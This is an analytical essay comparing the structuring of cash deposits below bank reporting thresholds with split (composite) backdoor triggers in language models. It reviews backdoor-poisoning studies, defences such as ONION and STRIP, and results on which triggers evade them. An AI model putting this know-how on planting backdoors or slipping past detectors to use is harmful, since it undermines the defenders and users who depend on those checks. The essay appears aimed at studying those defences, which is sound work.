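# Does structuring in financial crime offer a model for split backdoor triggers in neural networks?

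## Structured deposits and split triggers: what is being compared

Structuring means arranging cash transactions so that each one stays under the amount a bank must report to the government. Someone with $48,000 in cash might pay it all into a US bank account as six deposits of $8,000, because the bank has to report cash transactions of more than $10,000.

Some attacks on neural networks look similar to structuring. A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a trained network that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. An attacker can split this trigger into fragments. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to name the emotion in a short message, which it did correctly about 93% of the time. When the instruction contained the word "instantly" and the message contained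 "frankly", the model answered "joy" whatever the message was about. With only one of the two words present, it answered normally. Both words are ordinary, so a filter that checks the prompt word by word finds little to flag.

In both cases, someone divides something that would draw attention into pieces that don't, and a check on single pieces misses the whole. Whether the financial case explains anything more about the neural one depends on how the pieces are recombined, and a bank balance and a neural network may combine them quite differently.

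### What a bank has to report

A currency transaction report is a form that US banks send to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, requires one for each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other transfer involving more than $10,000 in cash. The bank must take identification from the person at the counter. According to FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, the law does not generally forbid handling large amounts of cash, and the bank files the report whatever the reason for the transaction, so a report is not an accusation. The $10,000 threshold may change, since the Treasury was considering raising it in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

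The rule already requires banks to add some deposits together. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from the council of US bank supervisors, tells banks to treat several cash deposits on one business day as a single transaction if they know the deposits were made by or on behalf of the same person. Two deposits of $8,000 on a Monday therefore count as $16,000 and produce a report, even if the customer used two branches. To avoid a report, the six deposits in the example must fall on six different days. FinCEN's guide describes a man who does much the same with $24,000 of criminal cash, buying wire transfers for $6,000 at a time and sometimes skipping a day.

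Spreading cash transactions over several days is still illegal if the purpose is to evade the reporting requirement. Under the definition in FFIEC's *Appendix G*, such transactions can count as structuring even if they never exceed $10,000 at one bank on one day.

### How a network gets from input to decision

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the usual starting point of the literature on backdoors, give a compact description. An image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then computes

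aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ is the output of the layer before, wᵢ and bᵢ are the layer's weights and constants, and φ is a simple function that bends the result so that the whole calculation is not one straight-line formula. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer, and the scores add up to 1. The decision is the answer with the highest score. A language model does the same thing repeatedly, with the possible next pieces of text as its answers.

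The difference between score and decision is important for this comparison. Suppose a message scores 0.70 for "sadness", 0.20 for "joy" and 0.10 for everything else. Adding one word shifts 0.15 from sadness to joy, so sadness scores 0.55 and joy 0.35, and the decision is still "sadness". A second word with the same effect brings sadness to 0.40 and joy to 0.50, which changes the decision to "joy". Anyone who recorded only the decisions would conclude that the first word did nothing, when it caused half of the total shift.

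### How a backdoor gets in

Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers match the correct answers, or labels, on a large set of examples. A poisoned example is one that an attacker has altered to implant a backdoor, typically by adding the trigger and replacing the correct label with a false one. The network learns to link the trigger to the false label the same way it learns everything else.

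Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They ran the attack for all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The networks gave the false digit on at least 99.91% of the images with the pixel, and their error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The researchers then tested US road signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified roughly 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

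Ordinary testing does not catch this, because a buyer normally checks a model on held-out clean examples. None of them contains the trigger, so the backdoored model does about as well as one without a backdoor. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) still uses the same basic definition, in which poisoned examples tie a trigger to a target output and the model behaves normally on clean input.

Gu and colleagues write the trigger as a function of the input that equals 1 if the backdoor pattern is there and 0 if it isn't. In their experiments the pattern was one patch in one place. A split trigger is a trigger divided into fragments, and in the version that Huang and colleagues built, the function equals 1 only if every fragment is present in its proper part of the prompt. Such a trigger is conjunctive. (Other split triggers are looser and can work with a fragment missing.)

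A network may learn to react to one fragment alone, so to get the strict version, Huang and colleagues included negative examples, which contain only some of the fragments and keep their normal answer. The fragments don't have to be words. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that requires both a particular token at the start of the input and an input of at least a certain length. Its training data keep the normal answer whenever either condition fails.

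Two measurements recur in this literature. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the full trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs with an incomplete or misplaced trigger that also produce that output. Huang and colleagues highlight a run on a 7-billion-parameter model in which the attack success rate was 100% and the false trigger rate was at most 2.06% for each of the seven kinds of faulty trigger they tried.

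As a baseline, the same experiment tested a version of the model trained without any poisoned examples. It answered "joy" on 16.5% of the inputs with the full trigger, presumably because some of the messages were joyful. It also answered "joy" by mistake on 2.2% to 3.0% of the inputs with a faulty trigger, and the backdoored model did so slightly less often. In that run, a single fragment therefore had no visible effect on the decision. Its effect on the score is unknown because both rates count only answers.

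### Checking one piece at a time

A per-feature detector scores each word, image region, neuron or contributor separately and raises an alarm when any one score passes a threshold. ONION, a defence for text, removes each word in turn and measures the change in perplexity, which is roughly how unlikely the sentence is according to a language model. If removing a word lowers the perplexity sharply, ONION flags that word as a possible trigger. The method works best on the rare or nonsensical words that many early text backdoors used as triggers.

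ONION did badly against the split trigger. Huang and colleagues report that it filtered out none of the fragments in the instruction and 12.1% of those in the message. Splitting may not explain all of this, because the fragments were common words in natural positions, and a one-word trigger chosen with the same care might well have passed too.

Detectors of this kind can also look inside the network. In the road-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was in the image, so a neuron-by-neuron check would have had something to find there. Whatever the feature, the rule has the same form as the bank's:

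- The bank files a report if dᵢ > $10,000 for any transaction i, where dᵢ is its amount in cash.
- The detector raises an alarm if sᵢ > τ for any feature i, where sᵢ is its score and τ is the threshold.

Neither rule depends on how many items fall just below its threshold. Six deposits of $8,000 pass if one does, and the same is true of six slightly odd words.

### The correspondence, row by row

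| In a bank | In a backdoored network | In dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Fragment of a trigger | Yes |
| Reporting line | Alarm threshold of a per-feature detector | No |
| Account holder | Input that carries the fragments, or contributor who supplies them | Yes |
| Daily total | Combined score | Yes |

The $10,000 reporting threshold is a good match for a detector's alarm threshold, except that it is public, while a defender sets the detector's threshold and can keep it private. The alert thresholds in banks' own monitoring software are a closer parallel because they are also private. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) presents a statistical test for whether money launderers have learned where such a threshold lies and are splitting transactions to stay below it. The test found no sign of this in real transaction data, but it relies on assumptions about launderers' behaviour that the paper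 does not test.

Matching deposits with fragments is harder. Each $8,000 deposit is a sixth of $48,000, and the depositor cannot change how the deposits add up. A fragment has no fixed value, because its contribution depends on the network's trained weights. In both Gu's and Huang's experiments, the attacker ran the training and so could influence how the fragments combined.

A bank connects the six deposits through the account holder, who has two possible counterparts in a split-trigger attack. The first is the prompt. When one prompt contains all the fragments, it connects them, and the detector has the complete set from the start. The second is a participant in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model by sending in updates computed on their own data. The fragments can then come from different participants, which looks more like smurfing, or structuring carried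 out through several people or accounts. This makes the results harder to interpret, because an attack by four participants has both a divided trigger and four attackers, and either could explain its success.

A bank knows what to add up for its daily total because everything is in dollars, but a defender first has to find a quantity worth combining. Various backdoor defenses do use aggregation, which means judging many small items by a combined total or statistic. STRIP, for example, judges an input as a whole. It blends an image with a series of clean ones and flags the input if the network's answer hardly ever changes. Huang and colleagues adapted STRIP to a version of their attack with one fragment in the image and one in the question. When set to flag 10% of clean inputs, it caught fewer than 30% of the backdoored ones. They suspect that the question often determines the answer even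 for clean images. If so, the result is evidence about STRIP more than about split triggers.

### Three views and three disputed points

Writers on AI have already borrowed from financial crime. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) name transaction structuring as their model for how a developer might divide a large training run to keep the computing power used by each part below a reporting threshold. In *The Salami Slicing Threat*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) borrow the name of a related fraud, which builds up a large sum from transfers too small to notice. They use it to describe conversations with a chatbot in which every message looks low-risk but the harm accumulates.

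Neither paper applies the comparison to backdoor triggers, and no other published work seems to either. The three views on triggers below are reconstructed from what technical papers define and measure, and the researchers cited did not argue for them.

One view is that a split trigger evades detectors the way structured deposits evade reports, because each piece stays below the threshold for a check. A rival view is that a trigger takes effect only when its pieces are combined, so no piece carries a share of the effect as a deposit carries a share of the money. A third view is that structuring is a good model for things that accumulate, such as model updates from many participants or computing power, but a poor one for triggers.

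The choice between them depends on three disputed points. The first is whether fragments add up inside the network even when its decision shows no sign of this. The second is whether splitting a trigger helps the attacker, or whether the benefit comes from having more attackers. The third is whether a defender can aggregate the pieces as a bank totals a day's cash.

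## How banks and regulators catch structuring

US banks file currency transaction reports automatically, using only arithmetic. They also file suspicious activity reports when a pattern of transactions looks wrong. Suspicious activity reports and the criminal charge of structuring both depend on a judgement about what the customer was trying to do, and the best-documented enforcement failures come from that judgement.

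### The daily total

Under 31 CFR 1010.313, banks must add up one person's cash transactions for a business day. The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), counts cash in and cash out separately, so a shopkeeper who deposits $7,000 and withdraws $6,000 has not crossed the threshold. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count as received on the next business day, so $8,000 deposited on a Saturday and another $8,000 deposited on the Monday count as $16,000 on Monday.

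Because the rule covers cash paid in on someone else's behalf, it extends to smurfing. If three friends each deposit $8,000 for the same person on the same day, the bank has to add the deposits up and report $24,000, provided it knows whose money it is. In symbols, the bank files a report if

Σ dᵢ > $10,000

where the sum runs over all the cash deposits dᵢ made by or for one person on one business day.

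### Reports on patterns

Six deposits of $8,000 on six different days don't trigger a report based on the daily total, but the bank may still have to file a suspicious activity report. Under 31 CFR 1020.320, a bank must send one to FinCEN when transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the reporting rules. The $5,000 can be the sum of many transactions spread over weeks.

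A teller may notice such a pattern, or monitoring software may raise an alert. An employee then compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the customer. Daily deposits of $8,000 are normal for a busy restaurant but odd for a salaried teacher. If the bank files a report, the law forbids it to tell the customer, who gets no chance to explain at this stage. Teams of federal, state and local investigators later read the reports and choose which cases to pursue.

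### The offence and the Ratzlaf case

Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. According to FindLaw's copy, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

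How much a person must know to be guilty of structuring was once disputed. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada, and had a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino said it would have to report a cash payment of that size but could accept a cashier's check without a report, and it provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. After learning that banks also had to report large cash transactions, Ratzlaf bought several cashier's checks from different banks, each for less than $10,000. A jury convicted him of structuring.

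Ratzlaf argued that he had not known structuring was illegal. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*, the appeals courts had agreed that this was no defence until one of them ruled otherwise in 1993. The Supreme Court ruled for Ratzlaf by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). At the time, the statute punished only people who "willfully" broke the structuring law, and the majority held that this meant knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The majority noted that people can have other reasons for keeping deposits small, such as fearing that bank reports would make a burglary more likely or wanting to hide money from a former spouse.

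Congress responded by deleting the word "willful" from the structuring law, as Williams recounts in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. Prosecutors must now prove that the person structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade that report. They don't have to prove that the person knew structuring was a crime, or that the money came from a crime. A saver who splits up a legal inheritance to keep it out of the bank's reports is guilty, even if the motive is fear of burglary.

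Amounts and dates alone cannot show whether someone is structuring, because the crime depends on intent. Suppose two grocers each deposit $8,000 a day for six days. One is depositing each day's takings, and the other is splitting up $48,000 from a safe to avoid a report. Their bank records are identical, but only the second has committed a crime. Someone defending a neural network can ignore intent, since a combination of words that makes a model misbehave is worth removing however it got there.

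### Why adding up works

Splitting $48,000 into parts doesn't change the total. It can only keep some of the parts out of a particular sum, by putting them on another day, in another person's name or in another bank. This gets harder as the amount grows. Moving $48,000 without exceeding the daily threshold takes at least five separate daily totals, and moving $480,000 takes at least 48. Each of these leaves a record, so a large sum that never triggers the automatic report leaves a long trail for the slower kind of check.

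Structuring is also easier to catch because money is interchangeable. A bank can add Monday's deposit to Friday's without knowing where either came from or estimating how much each one matters. A defender has to make that estimate for the fragments of a trigger.

Banks also need identity checks to tell which deposits belong to the same customer. Without them, a bank could total all the cash it received in a day, but not the cash from each customer. For a reportable transaction, the bank must record a specific identifying detail, such as a driver's licence number. Under FFIEC guidance, a note reading "known customer" is not enough.

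A weekly total can catch deposits that are spread over several days to stay under a daily threshold. A rule that reported anyone depositing more than $30,000 in cash in a week would catch the six deposits of $8,000 if at least four of them fell in the same week. It would also catch every restaurant that deposits more than $6,000 in cash on each of five days that week. The longer the period, the more ordinary businesses exceed any given threshold. This is a reason to treat a long-run total as grounds for a closer look and to keep the automatic report for a single day.

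### Too many deposits just under the line

People who avoid a threshold can distort the distribution of deposit amounts. Normally, the number of deposits falls fairly smoothly as the amount rises. If many customers trim their deposits to stay below $10,000, there will be more deposits than expected just under that amount and fewer just above it.

Suppose that a bank counts 1,000 deposits between $8,000 and $9,000 and 640 between $10,000 and $11,000. A smooth decline would put about 800 in the range between them. The bank finds 950, a surplus of 150. Chance variation in a count of 800 is about √800, or 28, so a surplus of 150 is more than five times as large as chance would usually produce. (A careful analyst would estimate the normal level from ranges further away, because structuring also thins out the deposits just above the line, and would allow for people's fondness for round numbers.)

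The surplus shows that some customers are probably avoiding the report, but not which ones. In this example, only 150 of the 950 deposits are surplus, about one in six, so an investigator who picked a deposit at random would usually pick an ordinary one.

Looking at one customer's history helps, but a run of deposits below $10,000 is weaker evidence of structuring than its low probability implies. On the smooth curve, a deposit between $9,000 and $11,000 has a 56% chance of falling below $10,000, so the probability that 20 such deposits in a row would all do so by chance is about 1 in 130,000. But the pattern could have an innocent cause other than chance. A shop unconcerned with the reporting rules might produce the same 20 deposits by going to the bank whenever its safe holds $9,000, perhaps because its insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash.

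The signal also depends on people knowing the threshold and keeping their transactions just below it. Deposits of $8,000 don't add to the count between $9,000 and $10,000, and neither do the $6,000 wire transfers in FinCEN's example. The $10,000 threshold is also much easier to learn than banks' private alert thresholds. A surplus is therefore a weak signal, which a bank can combine with others, such as the customer's weekly total.

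### Following money across accounts

A bank that looks at one account at a time can miss smurfing even with a long record of each account. To catch it, the bank has to analyze a network in which each account is a point and each payment is an arrow with an amount and a date. If 40 accounts each send $900 to the same account within a few days, no single payment stands out, but the receiving account has 40 incoming arrows that total $36,000. Analysts call this pattern a fan-in. In a related pattern, one account pays many intermediaries, which all pay the same final account.

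Real data are poor for testing such methods, because banks don't know which of their customers are laundering money undetected. In 2023, researchers at IBM led by Erik Altman published AMLworld, a simulated economy of people, companies and banks. The simulator plants laundering in eight different shapes, including the fan-in, among a much larger number of ordinary payments, so every payment has a correct label. Laundering schemes account for about one payment in 1,000 in the small dataset with more laundering and about one in 2,000 in the small dataset with less.

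Altman's team scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of laundering payments found (recall) with the share of alarms that were right (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that finds half of the laundering, with half of its alarms correct, has an F1 of 50%. One of the best methods in the paper counted shapes such as fan-ins around each payment and gave the counts to a standard classifier. Its F1 was about 63% on the dataset with more laundering and 27% on the one with less. A basic graph neural network, which repeatedly updates its description of each account using the accounts connected to it, scored about 29% and 8%.

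In 2024, Béni Egressy and colleagues changed the graph networks so that they could distinguish incoming payments from outgoing ones and recognise repeated payments between the same two accounts. This helped, but the best version's F1 score still fell from about 68% to about 33% on data where laundering was rarer. An F1 of 33% could mean finding a third of the laundering while two out of three alarms are false. Simulated launderers also don't change their behaviour when a detector improves, as real ones might, so these scores may overstate how well the methods work.

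AMLworld gives the detector another advantage that real banks lack, which is a view of payments at every bank.

### Where the view stops

Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank's daily total covers only its own branches. Someone who deposits $8,000 at each of three banks on one Monday has deposited $24,000, but no bank has a total above $8,000 to report. Splitting deposits across banks can still be an offence, because section 5324 covers structuring at "one or more" institutions. Ratzlaf's checks each came from a different bank, so the banks would not have added them together.

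FinCEN receives reports from all the banks and could in principle combine them, but an ordinary $8,000 deposit produces no report, so FinCEN has nothing to add up. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets banks share information with each other about suspected laundering, but participation is voluntary, and a bank needs some suspicion before it has anything to ask about. Deposits could be totaled across banks, but no single place lists them all with the depositor's name.

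### Seizing legally earned money

Enforcement can also fail in the opposite way, by catching people who had no other crime to hide. The clearest evidence is *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The report examined cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized property mainly because of structuring. It did so through civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting the owner of a crime.

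The auditors drew a random sample of 306 investigations from 431 and dropped five that did not fit. For 23 more, they could not tell where the money had come from. In 252 of the remaining 278, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any crime apart from the alleged structuring. Of those 252 cases, 210 concerned businesses, typically ones that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

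Investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of transactions to justify the seizures, and in most cases they interviewed the owners only afterwards. In 54 investigations, the owners gave a defence or explanation that TIGTA judged realistic, but in 43 of those it found no evidence that the IRS had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners took her case as far as a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a 90-day filing deadline.

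The 91% figure shows that the pattern was a poor sign of deeper crime, which the IRS said was the target of its seizure programme. It is not the share of people who had not structured, because legally earned money can be structured, as Ratzlaf's case showed, and the auditors found many of the patterns compelling. They looked only at civil forfeiture, so the sample excludes cases that went through criminal forfeiture. A detector can accurately flag a pattern and still do a lot of harm if there is usually no more serious crime behind it.

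In October 2014, during a newspaper investigation, the IRS said it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. In 2019, Congress put a similar limit into the Taxpayer First Act. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. The definition of the offence did not change, so a saver can still break the law by structuring deposits of a legal inheritance.

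### The thresholds in late 2026

The US government has recently lowered one cash threshold, dropped a plan to lower a threshold for transfers, and begun to consider raising the main threshold.

The lower cash threshold applies to money services businesses along the border with Mexico. These businesses provide financial services, such as money transfers, outside a bank. FinCEN can require extra reporting in a particular area for up to 180 days at a time. In March 2025 it began requiring reports of cash transactions above $200. Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025) reports that FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 that September. FinCEN renewed the requirement in March 2026 for parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

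The current version is FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), which runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027. It covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in parts of Texas and New Mexico, though court injunctions exempt some Texas businesses. The filing system was built for transactions above $10,000, so it may warn a business that its transaction is below that amount. In the order, FinCEN tells businesses to ignore this warning.

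Section 5324 also applies to these orders, so splitting cash to stay below $1,000 at one of these businesses is structuring too. FinCEN encourages the businesses to file suspicious activity reports when they see it. Someone would have to divide $48,000 into at least 49 pieces to stay below this threshold, compared with five for the national threshold. The drawback is that the businesses also have to report many people who are sending home a month's wages.

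Regulators also dropped the plan for transfers, partly because of similar objections. In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed that institutions keep records of transfers into or out of the United States from $250 upwards, down from $3,000. FinCEN also proposed lowering the threshold at which institutions must pass on identifying information with the payment. The agencies withdrew both proposals in November 2026, leaving the $3,000 thresholds in place, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*. The proposals had drawn nearly 3,000 comments, and some commenters warned that the changes would burden small institutions and drive people who send money home towards services with less oversight. The agencies attributed the withdrawal to the time that had passed and to changes in cryptocurrency markets and the law.

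The main $10,000 threshold, by contrast, is under pressure to rise. It has not changed since 1972, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), while prices have risen more than sevenfold. A Senate bill would raise the threshold to $30,000. In July, Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that FinCEN's director had said the Treasury might act. By September, the Treasury was also considering whether the rules should account for how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS. That change would add to the rules some of the context that bank employees already use to judge a pattern.

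A higher threshold would spare many ordinary customers a report, but someone with $48,000 could stay below it by making two deposits. Part of the banking industry also wants to end the aggregation requirement for currency transaction reports. Court (2026) asked for this, and for a review of the thresholds, in written testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2026. Without the requirement, banks would check each cash transaction alone, as a per-feature detector checks each word. Three $8,000 deposits on the same Monday would produce no automatic report, and the government would learn of the $24,000 only if someone at the bank found the deposits suspicious.

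## The view that a split trigger evades detectors as structured deposits evade reports

A bank that judged each cash deposit separately would miss any sum split into small enough deposits. On the first of the three views, many backdoor detectors have the same weakness. Suppose a detector gives each word a suspicion score and raises an alarm when any score exceeds 10. It catches a one-word trigger that scores 18 but misses a two-word trigger whose words score 9 each. The total is 18 in both cases, so if the network responds to the two words together, splitting the trigger does not weaken the attack.

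This explanation holds only if splitting a trigger makes each piece look less suspicious and the backdoor still works. There is good experimental evidence for both. But the explanation also depends on what a detector measures. A deposit's size both attracts attention and makes it useful to the depositor, whereas a word may attract attention for reasons unrelated to its effect on the network.

### How ONION scores a word

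Fanchao Qi and colleagues introduced ONION in *ONION* (2020). To compute perplexity, a language model reads a sentence of n words and gives each word a probability pᵢ based on the words before it. The perplexity of the sentence is

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 50, for example, the perplexity is 50. If P₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and Pᵢ is its perplexity without word i, the word's suspicion score, as given in *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025), is

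fᵢ = P₀ − Pᵢ

ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the network.

Suppose that "I feel lonely tonight" has a perplexity of 80. Inserting the meaningless string "cf" might raise it to 400, which gives "cf" a score of 320. Putting "frankly" at the front might raise it only to 90, which gives "frankly" a score of 10. Many innocent words score higher.

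ONION assumes that a trigger word makes a sentence less fluent, so it depends on finding a single word that fits badly with its neighbours. It calculates perplexity with a separate language model, such as GPT-2, and doesn't use the network it protects. The score therefore measures how odd a word is, not how strongly the backdoor reacts to it.

### How STRIP judges an image

STRIP looks for a trigger by checking whether the network's answer barely depends on the rest of the input. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) illustrated this in *STRIP* with a network they had trained to answer "7" whenever a small square appeared in the corner of an image. They blended a picture of an 8 with pictures of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The network's answer varied from blend to blend without the square but was always 7 with it.

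In the experiments, STRIP typically made 100 blends of each incoming image. For each blend it computes the entropy of the network's scores:

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the score for answer i. The entropy is 0 if the network puts everything on one answer, 1 if it is evenly divided between two, and about 3.3 if it is evenly divided between ten. STRIP flags the image if the average entropy over all the blends falls below a boundary. The defender can set this boundary using clean images alone, for example at the value that 1% of them fall below. At that setting, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square. It missed none of the triggered images in four other tests, which covered digits, everyday objects and road signs.

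STRIP depends on the trigger controlling the network's answer whatever else is in the image. Gao and colleagues planted ten such triggers in one network, each sufficient by itself, and found that STRIP caught them all. But they conceded that it might miss a trigger that works only on some kinds of image, for example on cats and aeroplanes but not ships.

Each fragment of a conjunctive trigger works only if the other fragments are also in the input. Gao and colleagues suggest a version of STRIP for text that replaces some words at random and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. If each word has a 30% chance of replacement, a one-word trigger survives 70% of the time, a two-word conjunctive trigger 49%, and a four-word one 24%. The answer therefore changes more often with a split trigger, as it would for a clean input, which makes the trigger harder to detect.

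This helps the attacker, but it is a poor match for structuring. The split trigger evades a check on the whole input because it breaks easily. Structured deposits evade checks on single deposits, but a check on the total catches them.

### The same two words, together and apart

The best evidence for the first view comes from the composite backdoor study by Huang and colleagues. They trained five language models, each with six to seven billion parameters, on three text datasets: emotional messages, tweets to classify as hateful or normal, and general instructions. Each trigger was divided between two common words, such as "instantly" and "frankly". When the examples with the full trigger equaled 10% of the original training set, the attack success rate was almost 100% for every model and dataset, and the false trigger rates were close to zero.

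The researchers also used perplexity to measure how odd the trigger words made each part of the prompt look. In the emotion dataset, adding one word to the instruction raised its perplexity by 505, and adding both raised it by 1,601. For the message, the increases were 572 and 1,294. Putting both words in one component also more than doubled the increase on the other two datasets.

Splitting the trigger therefore made each component look exactly as odd as it would with a one-word trigger, since it contained exactly one word. A filter that reads the instruction and the message separately is like two banks that each see one deposit. (The distributed backdoor attack of Chulin Xie and colleagues divides a trigger among participants in federated learning, so that each contributor supplies only a fragment.)

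The counterpart of the bank's total is the perplexity of the whole prompt. Huang and colleagues measured this too, and their figures make it possible to check whether the oddness of the fragments adds up:

| Rise in perplexity of the whole prompt | First word alone | Second word alone | Sum of the two | Both words, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 14.54 | 12.92 | 27.46 | 26.99 |
| Emotional messages | 14.48 | 11.64 | 26.12 | 26.96 |
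| General instructions | 26.52 | 3.29 | 29.81 | 19.55 |

On the first two datasets, the perplexity increases from the separate fragments added up almost as neatly as deposits do. Splitting also no longer helped on those datasets, because putting both words in the same component raised perplexity by between 22 and 31, about as much as splitting them did. On general instructions, the split pair raised perplexity by only about two thirds of the sum of the fragments' separate increases.

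This is the closest the text experiments come to structuring, because a divided trigger evades a check on each part but not a check on the whole. However, the quantity that adds up across the parts is the oddness of the text, which is separate from the network's response to the fragments.

A defender would also struggle to use this total. The figures in the table are differences between a prompt with the trigger words and the same prompt without them, and the defender sees only one version. Ordinary prompts differ widely in perplexity, so a rise of 27 may not stand out. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a check that flags inputs with unusual overall perplexity. Even with undivided triggers, the check flagged between 4% and 99% of clean inputs, depending on the dataset and the trigger. On one dataset it caught 99% of the inputs with a rare trigger word but also flagged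 97% of the clean ones. Similarly, a bank that set its weekly limit too low would flag restaurants' legitimate deposits.

### What the detectors caught

ONION missed nearly all the fragments of the split trigger when Huang and colleagues placed the words where they would read naturally. They also tried IMBERT, which removes words that receive unusually high attention inside the network, but the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

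Their STRIP test blended each image with 100 others, left the accompanying question unchanged and recorded how often the most common answer came up. It caught fewer than 30% of the triggered inputs.

None of these tests included an undivided trigger for comparison. ONION would have given "frankly" much the same score if it had been the whole trigger, because the score depends on the surrounding sentence.

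Dividing a conjunctive trigger can even be a disadvantage against a filter like ONION, because the filter has to remove only one fragment to disable the whole trigger. If it removes each word with a probability of 12.1%, independently of the others, a one-word trigger survives 88% of the time, a two-word trigger 77% and a six-word trigger 46%. By contrast, if a bank reports one of a depositor's six $8,000 deposits, the other $40,000 still goes unreported.

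Huang and colleagues used two words mainly to prevent accidental activation. People write "frankly" quite often, so ordinary users would soon discover a backdoor that responded to it alone. If one prompt in 500 contains each word, and the two occur independently, only one prompt in 250,000 contains both. Splitting therefore helps evasion indirectly, by letting the attacker use common words, which ONION tends to miss, without frequently setting off the backdoor.

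ONION may catch them more often than the original test suggested. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the same pair of words, setting ONION's threshold to flag about 5% of clean inputs. It flagged 50.5% of the triggered inputs in a dataset of news stories and 52.4% in one of questions, but only 9.7% in one of general instructions.

They also measured the attack success rate after ONION removed the suspicious words. On the news stories, the rate fell from between 56% and 98%, depending on the model, to between 26% and 50%. On the questions, it fell to between 2% and 50%. On the general instructions, it fell from 90% to 12%, which is hard to reconcile with the 9.7% of inputs flagged there. Filtering and flagging may have used different thresholds.

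The two studies' results probably differ because they placed the trigger words differently. Liu and colleagues inserted them at random positions, where a common word can look odd, while Huang and colleagues chose the positions. Both studies put two fragments in two components, so splitting alone was not enough to defeat ONION.

Splitting the trigger wasn't necessary to evade detection either. Liu and colleagues ran the same test on an undivided trigger, the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of the instruction. After filtering, the attack still succeeded at least 97.8% of the time. ONION flagged 5% to 6% of inputs containing the phrase, about its false alarm rate on clean inputs, presumably because each word in the phrase is easy to predict from the others. The paper's own attack used an emotional tone as its trigger, with no fixed words, and its success rate stayed at 97% or more.

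*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) later reported a similar result for a backdoor whose trigger appears in the model's own earlier answer, in wording that suits the conversation. On two of the model families tested, the backdoor's success rate stayed at or near 100% after ONION filtering in almost every setting.

These results undermine the first view as an explanation of how triggers evaded ONION. Triggers passed when every word fitted its context, whether or not the attacker had split them. A launderer has no equivalent option, because a $48,000 deposit is over the reporting threshold whatever banknotes it contains.

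The same results reveal little about checks that examine something else. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) grouped training examples by their answers and caught at least 97% of those with a two-word trigger, with no false alarms. They reported no ONION result for that trigger. With a one-word trigger, ONION caught every poisoned example but also flagged at least 76% of the clean ones, because the researchers set its threshold to zero.

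### What the split required

When a depositor splits $48,000 into smaller deposits, the bank adds them all to the balance, but an attacker who splits a trigger has to train the network to respond to the pieces together, which turned out to be hard.

Huang and colleagues first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on poisoned examples that all contained the full trigger. "Frankly" alone in the message then produced the false answer on 86% to almost 100% of test inputs, while "Instantly" alone in the instruction did so on less than 2%. The model had learned to give the false answer mostly in response to "Frankly", so the result was close to an ordinary one-word backdoor.

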